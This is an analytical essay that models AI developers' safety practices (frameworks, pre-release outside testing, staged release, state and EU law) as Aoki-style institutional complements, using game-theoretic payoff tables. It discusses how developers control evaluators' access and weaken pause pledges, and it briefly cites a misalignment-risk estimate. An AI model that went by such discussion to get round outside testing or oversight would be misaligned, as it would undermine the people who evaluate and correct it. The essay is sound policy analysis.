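# Institutional complementarity and AI developers' safety norms: building and testing a coordination model

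## The question, and the concepts it needs

Institutional complementarity is an idea from economics about why practices last. Two practices complement each other when each is more beneficial because people follow the other. The economist Masahiko Aoki built a model in which more than one such combination can persist. Since 2023, the companies that train the most capable AI models (developers, for short) have adopted safety practices that look very similar. Could mutual support among these practices explain both why they are alike and why they last?

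AI developers' safety policies have much in common. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, counted twelve developers that had published such policies by December 2025 in its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). All twelve describe safeguards on release, some form of oversight and a procedure for revising the policy. Nine set thresholds of dangerous capability, and eight give conditions for halting development. The same dangers also recur, above all help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. But by mid-2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own, even as they published fuller policies, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* cautions that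 the institute, which grades the companies, has long pressed for aggressive action against AI risk, though the wording of a pledge is easier to check than a grade.

The policies are also less alike than these counts suggest, because they share headings but differ a good deal in the content under them. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores twelve developers' policies and finds that a company adopting the best practice of every peer would score 54%, three times the median. If the developers had copied one another closely, that combined score would be near the median.

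### The practices and the developers

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on testing for dangerous capabilities and on what it will do if it finds them. In the version of OpenAI's framework that METR compared, a model reaches the "High" level for biology once it can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. OpenAI commits not to release such a model until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk.

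A system card describes a new model and reports how its developer tested it. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic judges that the model could help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a novel one. Anthropic also raises its estimate of the catastrophic risk posed by misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low".

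A pre-release evaluation is a test that the developer or an outside evaluator runs on a model before its release. METR tested Mythos 5.1 before release, and its findings agreed with Anthropic's view that the model posed a low risk of automating AI research. For the first time, Anthropic reportedly left the UK's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, out of this testing (Kelly, 2026, *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*). METR's work appears again in the November card for the next version, which *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) goes through. A developer can therefore keep up outside testing with one evaluator and let it lapse with another, so "outside testing persists" is too coarse to check.

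In a staged release, a developer gives a model, or its least restricted form, to a few users first. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes a staged release in June. The public got Fable 5, which had safeguards, while a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers got Mythos 5, the same model with some safeguards lifted. By November, organisations in cybersecurity and biomedical research could apply for the successor to Mythos 5, under the terms in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

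The Future of Life Institute grades nine developers: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI; the Chinese companies Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek; and the French company Mistral. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed a White House accord on voluntary safety practices dated 29 September 2026 (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*).

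Four developers in this group have not published a full safety framework. The three Chinese companies have published none, and the institute urges Mistral to publish a full one. Smaller developers elsewhere, such as Naver in South Korea and G42 in the United Arab Emirates, do have frameworks, and the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) found that the number of companies with them more than doubled in 2025. A model of why leading developers publish frameworks must allow for the four exceptions.

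### Equilibrium, and two games that are easy to confuse

Game theory studies situations in which the best choice for one agent depends on what others do. Its central concept is the Nash equilibrium, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* defines as a set of strategies, one for each player, such that no player could do better by changing its own while the others keep theirs. An outcome can therefore be an equilibrium even if every player would gain from changing strategies together.

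Much writing on AI competition starts from the prisoner's dilemma. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) uses it to set out a view the paper rejects, that states should race to build AGI (AI at least as capable as the best humans in every cognitive field). The players in the paper are mostly states, but the same structure fits two companies choosing between full speed and restraint. The other game in the table is the stag hunt, with payoffs from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Prisoner's Dilemma*. In the original fable, two hunters can catch a stag only together, but either can catch a hare alone, and here restraint corresponds to hunting the stag.

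| What the developer and its rival do | Developer's payoff, prisoner's dilemma | Developer's payoff, stag hunt |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 4 |
| Developer holds back, rival races | 0 | 0 |
| Developer races, rival holds back | 4 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 3 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a developer that races gets 4 instead of 3 if its rival holds back, and 2 instead of 0 if its rival races. Racing is better in both cases, so it strictly dominates holding back. The rival reasons the same way, so the only equilibrium is for both to race. Each then gets 2, which is worse than the 3 each would get if both held back.

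The stag hunt has two stable outcomes. If the rival holds back, the developer gets 4 by holding back and 3 by racing, so mutual restraint is stable. If the rival races, the developer gets 0 by holding back and 3 by racing, so mutual racing is also stable. Games with two or more stable outcomes in which the players' choices match are called coordination games. In the stag hunt, both players prefer mutual restraint, but they may still end up racing because they aren't confident that the other will hold back.

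Expectations separate the two games sharply. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), an early analysis of AI companies cutting corners on safety under competition, gives a rule for when caution is rational. Let *p* be the probability that the rival holds back. The developer should hold back if

*p* × (both hold back) + (1 − *p*) × (holds back alone) > *p* × (races alone) + (1 − *p*) × (both race).

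With the stag hunt's numbers this becomes 4*p* > 3, so the developer holds back if it thinks the chance of its rival doing so is above three quarters. With the prisoner's dilemma's numbers it becomes 3*p* > 2 + 2*p*, which requires *p* to be greater than 2. A probability can't exceed 1, so the developer won't hold back however much it trusts its rival. Reassurance, published policies and talks between companies can change behaviour in the stag hunt, but in the prisoner's dilemma somebody has to change the payoffs.

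Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing is riskier, and winning less decisive, than its advocates suppose. They lower the payoff for mutual racing from 2 to 1 and the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3, and conclude that racing no longer dominates. This is true of strict dominance, but racing is still weakly dominant. If its rival holds back, a developer gets 3 whether or not it races. If its rival races, it gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Even slight doubt about the rival's restraint therefore makes racing the better choice. Mutual restraint is an equilibrium that can withstand such doubt only if racing alone has a strictly lower payoff than mutual restraint.

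The game that AI developers face may well vary with the practice. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of test scenarios for AI models, matches capability races with the prisoner's dilemma, the adoption of safe practices with the stag hunt, and standard-setting with coordination games. Researchers chose these labels for plausible reasons, but did not measure developers' payoffs to get them. A modeller who uses the stag hunt for safety practices therefore assumes from the start that there are two stable outcomes.

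### Complements and substitutes

Two players' actions are strategic complements when one player doing more increases what the other gains from doing more, and strategic substitutes when it reduces that gain. If several developers submit their models to the same outside evaluator and customers learn to read its reports, another developer gains more from submitting its own model, so submissions are complements. If one developer pays for a public set of safety tests that anyone may use, its rivals have less reason to build their own, so developers' investments in tests are substitutes.

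In the table's stag hunt, a developer's gain from holding back is 4 − 3 = 1 when its rival holds back and 0 − 3 = −3 when its rival races. Each developer's restraint raises the other's gain from restraint, so the two are complements. In the prisoner's dilemma, the corresponding gains are 3 − 4 = −1 and 0 − 2 = −2. Restraint is a complement here too, because the rival's restraint raises the gain from −2 to −1, but both gains are negative, so neither developer holds back.

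Complementarity alone does not guarantee multiple equilibria. For mutual restraint and mutual racing both to be stable, a developer's gain from caution must be positive when the other developer is cautious and negative when it is not. An argument for two equilibria must therefore show that one developer's caution turns the other's loss from caution into a gain, not merely that it reduces the loss.

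### What would count as lock-in

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares an equilibrium in economics to a physical system at rest, which stays as it is until an outside force disturbs it. The comparison leaves out how the system came to rest. The concept of lock-in includes that history. A rule is locked in when it persists after the conditions that produced it have gone, because no agent gains by dropping it alone.

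Someone who claims lock-in therefore has to name the original cause and show that it ended, that the practice continued, and that a developer quitting alone would have lost by it. Any of these can turn out false. For example, developers might begin outside testing to please a government that later loses interest. If they continue because customers would take a missing report as a bad sign, the practice has locked in. If they stop within a year, it had not locked in, however firmly everyone followed it before. While the government is still asking for the testing, nobody can tell yet. Light testing can lock in just as thorough testing can.

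Similarity between developers' safety frameworks is not enough to show that each developer gains from its rivals having one. Developers with similar models face similar dangers and may arrive at similar tests without caring what the others do. They may also have worked from the same template. METR introduced the idea of these policies in 2023, the first one appeared that September, and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 sixteen companies agreed to publish their own. Frameworks written from a shared template would be similar even if no developer gained from its rivals' frameworks.

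Habit is harder to distinguish from lock-in, because it can also outlast its cause. A developer follows a habit because nobody has recently asked whether it is worthwhile. A new chief executive or a sharp rise in the cost of testing will usually prompt someone to ask. If the practice survives because the developer expects to lose out by being the only one to drop it, that is evidence of lock-in. If the developer drops it and nothing bad follows, it was probably habit.

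The third rival explanation is the law, and by 2026 it is a serious one. California's Senate Bill 53, which METR quotes, requires large developers to write, follow and publish a safety framework. The Future of Life Institute links the fuller frameworks of 2026 to approaching American and European compliance deadlines. Governments also intervene in releases. The institute records that the US Commerce Department ordered Fable 5 suspended within days of its public launch in June, citing national security. A developer that publishes because a statute requires it, or restricts access because a government orders it, is responding to a cause that still operates, so continued publication is weak evidence of lock-in. Practices that the law leaves to developers are a better test. Pledges to pause are one such practice, and four developers have weakened theirs, which counts against the view that the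 whole set of practices has locked in.

### The steps of the task

Testing the explanation takes five steps, and the order matters. First, the modeller specifies the domains (settings in which one set of agents chooses among the same rules), the agents in each and the rules open to them. Second, the modeller checks whether the payoffs really make caution more worthwhile for one side when the other is cautious. Third, the modeller finds the equilibria and sees whether there is more than one. Fourth, the modeller tests the assumptions, above all Aoki's assumption that agents in each domain respond only to the rule in the other. That assumption is doubtful for developers, who compete, watch one another and negotiate. Fifth, the modeller compares the result with the record, which is hard because many frameworks are so vague that outsiders struggle to tell whether a developer kept its commitments.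 If the model doesn't fit the record, adjusting the payoffs is justified only if there is evidence for the adjustment apart from the behaviour it is supposed to explain.

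## Write down Aoki's model of two domains

Aoki set out the model in chapter 8.3 of *Toward a Comparative Institutional Analysis* (2001), and Landini and Pagano (2023), in *Institutional Complementarity*, call it the canonical formal version of the idea. It has two domains, A and B, each with its own set of agents. Each agent in domain A chooses between rules A1 and A2, and each agent in domain B chooses between B1 and B2. An agent's payoff depends on its own choice and on the rule that prevails in the other domain. Technology and the natural environment stay constant.

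All agents in domain A share one payoff function, u, and all agents in domain B share another, v. An agent in domain A gets u(A1; B1) from following A1 while agents in domain B follow B1. In both functions, the agent's own choice comes before the semicolon and the other domain's rule comes after it.

In Aoki's sense, a rule becomes an institution once it is an equilibrium choice in its domain. Aoki (2003), in *Institutional Complementarities between Organizational Architecture and Corporate Governance*, describes institutions as shared beliefs about how people repeatedly play a game. These beliefs last because they reflect what people do. A statute changes payoffs, but people may not behave as the legislature intended, so a statute is not an institution by this definition.

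### The two conditions

The model has one condition for each domain:

u(A1; B1) − u(A2; B1) ≥ u(A1; B2) − u(A2; B2)

v(B1; A1) − v(B2; A1) ≥ v(B1; A2) − v(B2; A2)

In the first line, the left side is an agent's gain from choosing A1 over A2 when B1 prevails, and the right side is that gain when B2 prevails. The condition holds if the gain is at least as large under B1 as under B2. The second line is the corresponding condition for agents in domain B. Economists call this property increasing differences. A game in which every player's payoff has this property is supermodular if it also meets some technical conditions. *Strategic complementarity in games* (2024) defines supermodular games for any number of players.

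Both conditions depend only on differences in payoff, not on payoff levels. Suppose u(A1; B2) and u(A2; B2) both rose by 10. The right side of the first condition would not change, because the two increases cancel. Agents in domain A would be happier under B2 but would make the same choices as before.

For the same reason, the conditions allow two equilibria but do not guarantee them. For both to exist, the gain must also change from negative to positive, as in the stag hunt, so zero must lie between the two sides of each condition. When it does, Aoki calls A1 and B1 institutional complements, and likewise A2 and B2.

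### Developers and outside evaluators

Let the agents in domain A be developers. They choose between releasing a model after outside testing (A1) and releasing it on schedule (A2). The agents in domain B are outside evaluators, who choose between thorough tests before release (B1) and light tests (B2). In each cell below, the developer's payoff comes first and the evaluator's second.

| | Evaluators follow B1 (thorough) | Evaluators follow B2 (light) |
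|---|---|---|
| Developers follow A1 (after testing) | 6, 5 | 1, 4 |
| Developers follow A2 (on schedule) | 5, 0 | 3, 2 |

The numbers are invented, but they fit a plausible story. When evaluators test thoroughly, a developer that waits gets a report that customers trust, which is worth slightly more than an earlier release (6 against 5). When evaluators test lightly, waiting delays the release and nobody trusts the report (1 against 3). If developers wait for the findings, an evaluator does better by testing thoroughly than by testing lightly (5 against 4). If they don't wait, thorough findings arrive too late to affect the release and the evaluator has wasted its money (0 against 2).

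A developer's gain from A1 is 6 − 5 = 1 under thorough testing and 1 − 3 = −2 under light testing. An evaluator's gain from B1 is 5 − 4 = 1 if developers wait and 0 − 2 = −2 if they don't. Both conditions hold, since 1 is greater than −2, and in each domain one gain is positive and the other is negative.

That gives two equilibria, a strict pair (A1 and B1) and a lax pair (A2 and B2). If everybody follows the strict pair, a developer that switches alone drops from 6 to 5 and an evaluator that switches alone drops from 5 to 4. Under the lax pair, a developer that switches alone drops from 3 to 1 and an evaluator drops from 2 to 0. The other two combinations can't last, because developers who wait for light tests would get 3 instead of 1 by releasing on schedule, and evaluators who test thoroughly for developers that don't wait would get 2 instead of 0 by testing lightly.

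### The threshold share

In Aoki's model a single rule prevails in each domain. Real domains are often mixed, with some evaluators testing thoroughly and others lightly, and handling this takes one more assumption. Let *q* be the share of evaluators that test thoroughly, and suppose that a developer's payoff is the average over evaluators, as it would be if the developer were equally likely to deal with any of them. It should then choose A1 if

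6*q* + 1(1 − *q*) > 5*q* + 3(1 − *q*).

This simplifies to 1 + 5*q* > 3 + 2*q*, so *q* > 2/3. The threshold share, the fraction of agents in the other domain that must follow a rule before the matching rule gives the higher payoff, is two thirds. For evaluators, let *p* be the share of developers that wait for testing. Thorough testing gives the higher payoff if 5*p* > 4*p* + 2(1 − *p*), which also simplifies to *p* > 2/3.

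Dividing the loss from choosing A1 in the wrong environment by the sum of that loss and the gain from choosing it in the right one gives the same number more quickly: 2 / (2 + 1) = 2/3. The threshold depends only on this loss and gain, so it makes no difference that the strict pair gives developers 6 and the lax pair only 3. If half of the evaluators test thoroughly, a developer expects 3.5 from waiting and 4 from releasing on schedule, so it releases on schedule, although it would get 6 if everyone were strict.

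With few agents, the share making a given choice can change only in large steps. If two of three evaluators test thoroughly, the share is exactly two thirds and a developer is indifferent between waiting and not waiting. Waiting is strictly better only if all three test thoroughly. With nine developers, the number graded by the Future of Life Institute, at least seven must wait for thorough testing to be an evaluator's better choice.

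### When one rule dominates

Suppose a legislature fines developers 3 for releasing without outside testing. The payoffs from A2 fall to 2 under thorough testing and 0 under light testing, while those from A1 stay at 6 and 1. Choosing A1 over A2 now gains developers 4 under thorough testing and 1 under light testing. The condition on differences still holds by the same margin, but A1 is now better whatever evaluators do. Developers choose A1, evaluators respond with B1, and the strict pair is the only equilibrium, however long developers had been releasing on schedule before the fine.

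Lowering the payoffs from A1 can have the opposite effect. If outside testing delays every release enough to reduce a developer's payoffs from A1 by 2, they fall to 4 and −1. A2 is then better in both environments, so only the lax pair remains.

If the payoff from A1 relative to A2 changes by the same amount *c* under both kinds of testing, the developer's gains become 1 + *c* and −2 + *c*. Zero lies between them only if *c* is greater than −1 and less than 2. Which pair prevails depends on history within that range and on payoffs outside it. Anyone who wants to explain a practice by complementarity has to show that the developers in question are inside the range, which can't be done with invented numbers.

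With a fine of 1, which is inside the range, both pairs remain equilibria. The fine reduces the developers' threshold share from two thirds to one third, so fewer evaluators need to be thorough before developers do better by waiting. But if all evaluators test lightly, developers will pay the fine rather than wait. Aoki makes a similar point about a real statute. Japan's Commercial Code gave minority shareholders some of the strongest rights anywhere at company meetings, yet shareholders did not normally control Japanese firms. Aoki suggests this was because the way those firms organised work did not suit shareholder control.

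### Which pair is better

In the base example, everyone prefers the strict pair, which gives developers 6 instead of 3 and evaluators 5 instead of 2. The lax pair can still prevail if developers were already releasing on schedule when evaluators first had to decide how to test. Evaluators facing A2 choose B2, and developers facing B2 stay with A2, so nobody gains from moving first.

Developers and evaluators can also prefer different pairs. Suppose light testing (B2) adds 4 to a developer's payoff whether it waits or releases on schedule, perhaps because light tests uncover fewer embarrassing faults. The developer's payoffs under B2 become 5 for waiting and 7 for releasing on schedule. The difference is still −2, so the equilibria and the threshold share don't change. But developers now get 7 in the lax pair and 6 in the strict pair, while evaluators still get 2 in the lax pair and 5 in the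 strict pair. If developers can choose first and commit to their choice, they will release on schedule and evaluators will respond with light testing. Evaluators would need similar power to bring about the strict pair.

"Better for all" refers only to the agents in the model. If the evaluators' payoffs under A2 also rose by 4, agents in both domains would prefer the lax pair, 7 to 6 and 6 to 5. People harmed by a badly tested AI model have no payoff in the game, so a modeller who wants to claim that the strict pair is better for society has to argue for that separately.

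### The Japanese main bank and the labour market

Aoki developed the idea to explain how Japanese firms worked. In *The Contingent Governance of Teams* (1994), he designed a form of governance for firms whose members produce as a team, and argued that it could work better alongside an imperfect labour market and a bank-centred financial system. His 2003 paper explains the mechanism step by step.

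The manager and workers all contribute to output, but none of them can see exactly how hard the others try. If ten people share the output equally, someone who works an extra hour makes all of the extra effort but receives only a tenth of what it produces, so each is tempted to leave the effort to others. According to Aoki, the members can't solve this problem just by changing how they divide the output among themselves, so somebody outside the team has to impose discipline.

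In Japan this was the main bank, the one bank that had a special long-term relationship with the firm. At the end of each period, the bank can see how much the team produced, which ordinary investors can't. Who controls the firm then depends on that output.

| Team's output | Who gains or loses | What happens to the firm |
|---|---|---|
| Highest | Members share what remains after fixed payments to investors and the bank | It continues under its members' control |
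| Next highest | The bank keeps what remains after fixed payments to members and investors | It continues, with the bank in control |
| Low | The bank makes the same payments and covers the shortfall | It continues, because the bank rescues it |
| Lowest | The bank covers a smaller shortfall, because investors receive less | The bank closes it, and members get a minimum income and look for other work |

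Members work hard because they fear the bank will close their firm, and how much they fear it depends on what they could earn elsewhere. If most firms rely on team work, people's skills suit one particular firm and are worth much less to another, so members would lose a lot if their firm closed, and the bank's threat is effective. The threat is weak if skills transfer easily. The spread of team work therefore makes bank monitoring more effective, and bank monitoring makes team work workable.

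A1 could be finance through a main bank, and A2 finance from arm's-length investors. B1 could be teamwork using firm-specific skills, and B2 individual work using general skills. In *Institutional complementarities in the dynamic comparative analysis of capitalism*, Amable (2015) describes the American system in terms close to A2 and B2, with strong financial incentives for individuals and relatively little teamwork.

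The bank also needs a reason to pay for rescues. *The Myth of the Main Bank* (Miwa and Ramseyer, 2001) summarises Aoki's account, in which the government supplied that reason. Officials capped the interest that banks paid on deposits, kept new banks out and controlled permission to open branches. This made banking profitable and gave the government a way to punish a bank that abandoned viable firms. If profits were too small, banks would close firms worth saving, but if they were too large, banks would rescue firms that deserved to close, and members who expected a rescue would have less reason to work. Government is a third domain in this account, so a model with two domains simplifies even Aoki's own case.

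Amable attributes the fit between long-term employment and the main bank system in Japan mostly to chance. He traces long-term employment to the early twentieth century, when large firms wanted to reduce turnover, and the main bank system to the years after the Second World War, when it was meant to serve national economic development. So a good fit between two practices is not evidence that anyone adopted one for the sake of the other.

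The arrangement could still change despite the fit between the two domains. *Relational Financing as an Institution and its Viability under Competition* (Aoki and Dinc, 1997) reports that deregulation led Japanese companies to raise more of their money by selling bonds from the late 1970s. In the model, this raises the payoff from A2 whatever workers do, and a large enough rise removes the first equilibrium. Aoki and Jackson later found a greater variety of governance in Japan, including a new dominant form that became viable as the old complementarities weakened.

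Miwa and Ramseyer reject the Japanese example altogether. They argue that Japanese firms kept workers on in bad times because the courts would not let them dismiss people, that workers did not invest heavily in skills specific to one firm, and that main banks neither agreed in advance to rescue firms nor monitored them for other lenders. If they are right about the courts, long employment would have lasted without any help from the banks, as in the dominance case, with the law in place of the fine. Their objection means that the best-known example of institutional complementarity may not be one. Because Aoki's algebra holds whether or not they are right, a modeller needs direct evidence that each practice raises the gain from the other.

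Miwa and Ramseyer make another criticism that also applies to AI developers. Aoki says that Japanese workers all acquired the same kind of skill because people copy their most successful peers. They reply that the uniformity comes mostly from his assumption that the workers are identical. In the two-domain model, too, developers with the same payoff function who face the same rule will all make the same choice, unless they are indifferent. The model can explain why developers settle on one rule and keep it, but not why they are alike, because it assumes that they are.

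The model doesn't need to assume that all developers have the same preferences. Aoki points out in *Two Types of Linkages* that the definition of complementarity also works when players' preferences differ. Each developer would then have its own gains and its own threshold share, and one with little to gain from a trusted report might release on schedule even if every evaluator were thorough. Such differences might explain why the four developers lack a full safety framework, but a modeller would need evidence that their payoffs differ.

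### Technology and property rights

Ugo Pagano and Robert Rowthorn built one of the earliest models of this kind in the early 1990s. In it, the people who choose a technology take property rights as given, and the people who settle property rights take the technology as given. Strong rights for capital owners favour specialised equipment whose use is hard to monitor, and a firm that depends on such equipment has good reason to give the equipment's owners strong rights. Highly specialised labour and strong rights for workers support each other in a similar way.

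Oliver Williamson and others had explained how technology shapes rights, while radical economists had stressed how rights shape technology. Pagano and Rowthorn needed both effects, because rights and technology support each other only if each shapes the other. Applied to testing, Aoki's model also requires effects in both directions. If developers often wait for outside tests where evaluators are thorough, thorough evaluators may be attracting careful developers, or careful developers may be giving evaluators a reason to be thorough. A correlation between the two practices can't separate these effects.

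### What the model assumes about who affects whom

Agents in domain A don't interact directly with agents in domain B. Developers and evaluators don't bargain, make each other promises or threaten to go elsewhere. They affect each other only through the rule that prevails in each domain.

Each agent also takes the other domain's rule as a parameter, that is, as a fact it can't change. This assumption keeps the lax pair stable. A developer could be so large that evaluators would switch to thorough testing if it alone began to wait for them. Its payoff would fall from 3 to 1 when it began to wait, then rise to 6 once the evaluators followed. If it expected them to follow soon enough, it would switch, and the lax pair would break down. Taking the rule as a parameter is reasonable for one worker among millions in the Japanese labour market, but harder to defend for one developer among nine.

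Finally, an agent's payoff does not depend directly on what other agents in its own domain do. The function u depends only on the developer's own choice and the evaluators' rule. Suppose evaluators are thorough and eight of nine developers release on schedule. The ninth still gets 6 from waiting and 5 from not waiting, as if the other eight had also waited. It loses no customers to faster rivals. The other eight can hurt it only indirectly, if evaluators respond to them by testing less.

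Aoki's main bank case doesn't fully satisfy this restriction. What a worker can earn elsewhere depends on how other firms organise their work, so those firms' choices affect the payoff from team work in any one firm. Aoki also uses complementarity more broadly than the two-domain model does. In *T-forms of Organization Revisited and A Trans-disciplinary Framework for Institutional Analysis* (2003), he allows the same players to act in both domains. He treats separately, as linked games, cases in which players coordinate their own choices across domains instead of taking the other domain's rule as given.

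## Choose the domains, the players and the rules

A modeller can write Aoki's two conditions for any pair of groups choosing between any pair of rules, so the model has no content until the modeller decides what counts as a domain, who acts in it and which rules they choose between. Those decisions come before any evidence about payoffs and can predetermine the answer.

Definitions alone can make two rules depend on each other. Suppose a modeller defines A1 as "release with a thorough outside report". If evaluators test lightly, no such report exists and developers can't follow A1, so the two strict rules depend on each other only because of the wording. The base example instead defines A1 as waiting for outside testing, whatever its quality. A developer could then wait for a light test, even if it would regret doing so, and all four cells describe possible outcomes.

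Leaving something out of the model can also make two practices look complementary when they aren't. If developers publish safety frameworks only because a statute requires them to, a modeller who omits the statute will see frameworks and outside testing persist together, and may wrongly conclude that each sustains the other.

At least three specifications of the model are plausible. One pairs developers' release practice with evaluators' testing, another pairs developers' safety frameworks with the law, and a third pairs developers' disclosure with the demands of large customers and insurers.

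### Release practice and outside testing

This is the pairing in the base example, where thorough testing makes a report worth waiting for and waiting makes thorough findings useful.

A1 should mean only that the developer waits for a test, not that a failed test stops the release. If A1 also required that, it might have no followers among OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google. *紐約AI監管開第一槍！新安全法上路，OpenAI、Anthropic面臨嚴格審查* (張, 2026) reports that at a New York City Council hearing in October 2026, representatives of the four companies could not promise to block a release automatically if a model had not passed independent safety tests.

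Evaluators are different kinds of institution. METR is a non-profit funded mostly by donations. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the US government, and the AI Security Institute is part of the British one. In November 2026 New York launched a research centre with $55 million in funding at the state university in Binghamton, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). The centre will evaluate advanced models and help a state office review developers' frameworks, 張 reports.

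Most evaluators can test a model before release only if its developer lets them. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of AI rules, reports that CAISI has agreements for such tests with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and that a presidential order in June 2026 left this kind of access voluntary. The European Union's AI Office has more power, because since August 2026 it has been able to evaluate models itself and obtain access where necessary, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026).

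Donors and taxpayers fund these bodies, so a developer can't cut their budgets, though it can deny most of them access. In Illinois, developers with annual revenue above $500 million will instead have to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* describes this duty as new among the state laws. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer must publish a summary of the audit, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. The developer will have to give an auditor access, but an auditor that hopes to be hired again the next year has some reason to be lenient.

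Because of these differences, evaluators probably don't all share the payoff function v. In the base example, a thorough test is worth 0 to an evaluator if the developer doesn't wait. That value may be too low for CAISI, which has to assess what new models mean for national security and can use findings that arrive after a release. If late findings are valuable enough, thorough testing is CAISI's better choice whatever developers do. A modeller may have to limit domain B to one kind of evaluator or give each kind its own payoffs.

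The agents are fairly separate, since evaluators don't sell rival models, but developers control how much access evaluators get. A developer that gives an evaluator only three days with a model has in effect chosen light testing for the evaluator. The best fix is probably to count the length and depth of access as part of the developer's rule. B1 and B2 then cover only what evaluators do with the access they get, such as how many people they assign and how hard they try to break the safeguards.

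### Safety frameworks and the law

In this specification, the agents in domain A are again developers, who choose either a specific framework or a vague one. The agents in domain B are legislators and the officials who enforce their laws. They choose whether to make frameworks compulsory or leave them voluntary. By December 2026, three sets of rules mattered most.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU code of practice for general-purpose AI |
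|---|---|---|---|
| Who must have a framework | Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue and a model trained with more than 10^26 operations | The same | Signatories whose models pose "systemic risk", which the EU presumes above 10^25 operations |
| What it must contain | The developer's approach to ten topics | The same ten topics, "in detail" | Measurable risk tiers, and who is responsible for managing risk |
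| Outside evaluators | Optional, but the developer must disclose how far it used them | The same | Compulsory, with two exceptions |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life | 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Penalties | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million | Fines and removal from the market, under the EU's AI Act |
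| Status in December 2026 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Voluntary, but the EU has enforced the underlying law since 2 August 2026 |

*SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (California Legislature, 2025) lists ten topics that a developer's framework must cover, including thresholds for dangerous capabilities, the safeguards tied to those thresholds, the use of third parties, the security of unreleased models and the risks of using a model inside the company. The statute doesn't specify how high the thresholds or how strong the safeguards must be, so a developer can choose undemanding ones and comply by describing them accurately and keeping to them. The developer can also weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

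RAISE copies most of this. Where SB 53 refers to how a developer "approaches" each topic, RAISE's text (New York State Senate, 2026) uses "handles" and adds the words "in detail". Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* treats the required frameworks as identical. But New York is building more enforcement capacity. Developers have been able to register since 10 November, and a week later the attorney general announced a dedicated unit, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). The state may also add requirements, and the governor has raised the possibility of a "kill switch", according to Spangler's *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (2026).

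The EU code's requirements are more substantive. METR quotes its requirement that risk tiers be measurable and include at least one that the model has not reached. A framework must also identify who oversees risk, who owns it, who supports and monitors its management and who provides assurance, according to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026). A signatory can skip outside evaluation if its model is similar to one already considered safe, or if it can't find suitable evaluators. CSIS notes that even this softened duty was hotly debated.

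European enforcement had started by December but was at an early stage. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about recent safety incidents. It also covers an open letter complaining that the most demanding duties still depend on developers' own declarations. In the United States, a federal law could still override the state laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes one such proposal, but Congress had passed no general law on private AI systems by early November, according to 張.

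A modeller can't tell from public information which developers the state laws cover, and therefore which belong in this domain, because developers rarely publish how much computing they use. CSIS relies on outside estimates that put only three models above 10^26 operations in May 2026, two from xAI and one from OpenAI. Chip Dispatch expects Anthropic to register in New York as well.

Each domain can change payoffs in the other, but the direction of each effect is uncertain. A law that punishes developers for having no framework makes publishing one more attractive. But a duty to comply with the published framework makes specific promises riskier than vague ones, because breaking a specific promise is easier to detect. The law could therefore produce more frameworks with less in them. A $1 million fine is also less than 0.2% of the annual revenue of any developer that counts as large, so the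 fine alone may not make publishing a dominant strategy.

In the other direction, both statutes include a finding that the major developers had already adopted frameworks voluntarily. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* observes that much of SB 53 codifies what large companies already said they did. CSIS finds that modest bills of this kind passed while heavier ones failed. This suggests that legislators find it easier to require a practice that developers already follow. But the statutes' findings also describe some developers' disclosures as inconsistent and insufficient, and poor voluntary practice is itself a reason to legislate.

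Developers and legislatures are also poorly separated. A few legislatures write the rules, and each is large enough to change what developers do. Developers lobby them, and large developers will pay the fees that fund New York's oversight office. For most purposes it is better to treat an enacted law as a change in developers' payoffs, like the fine in the base example, than as a second domain. Explaining why legislatures passed these laws requires a different model, in which developers and legislators can influence each other directly.

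### Disclosure and what buyers demand

The third specification leaves government out. Developers choose whether to disclose a lot or a little about their safety testing. Large customers and insurers choose whether to demand evidence of testing or accept a developer's word. If many buyers demand evidence, a developer that discloses wins contracts. If many developers disclose in a comparable form, a buyer can easily demand evidence, because it can compare the reports and go elsewhere if one is missing.

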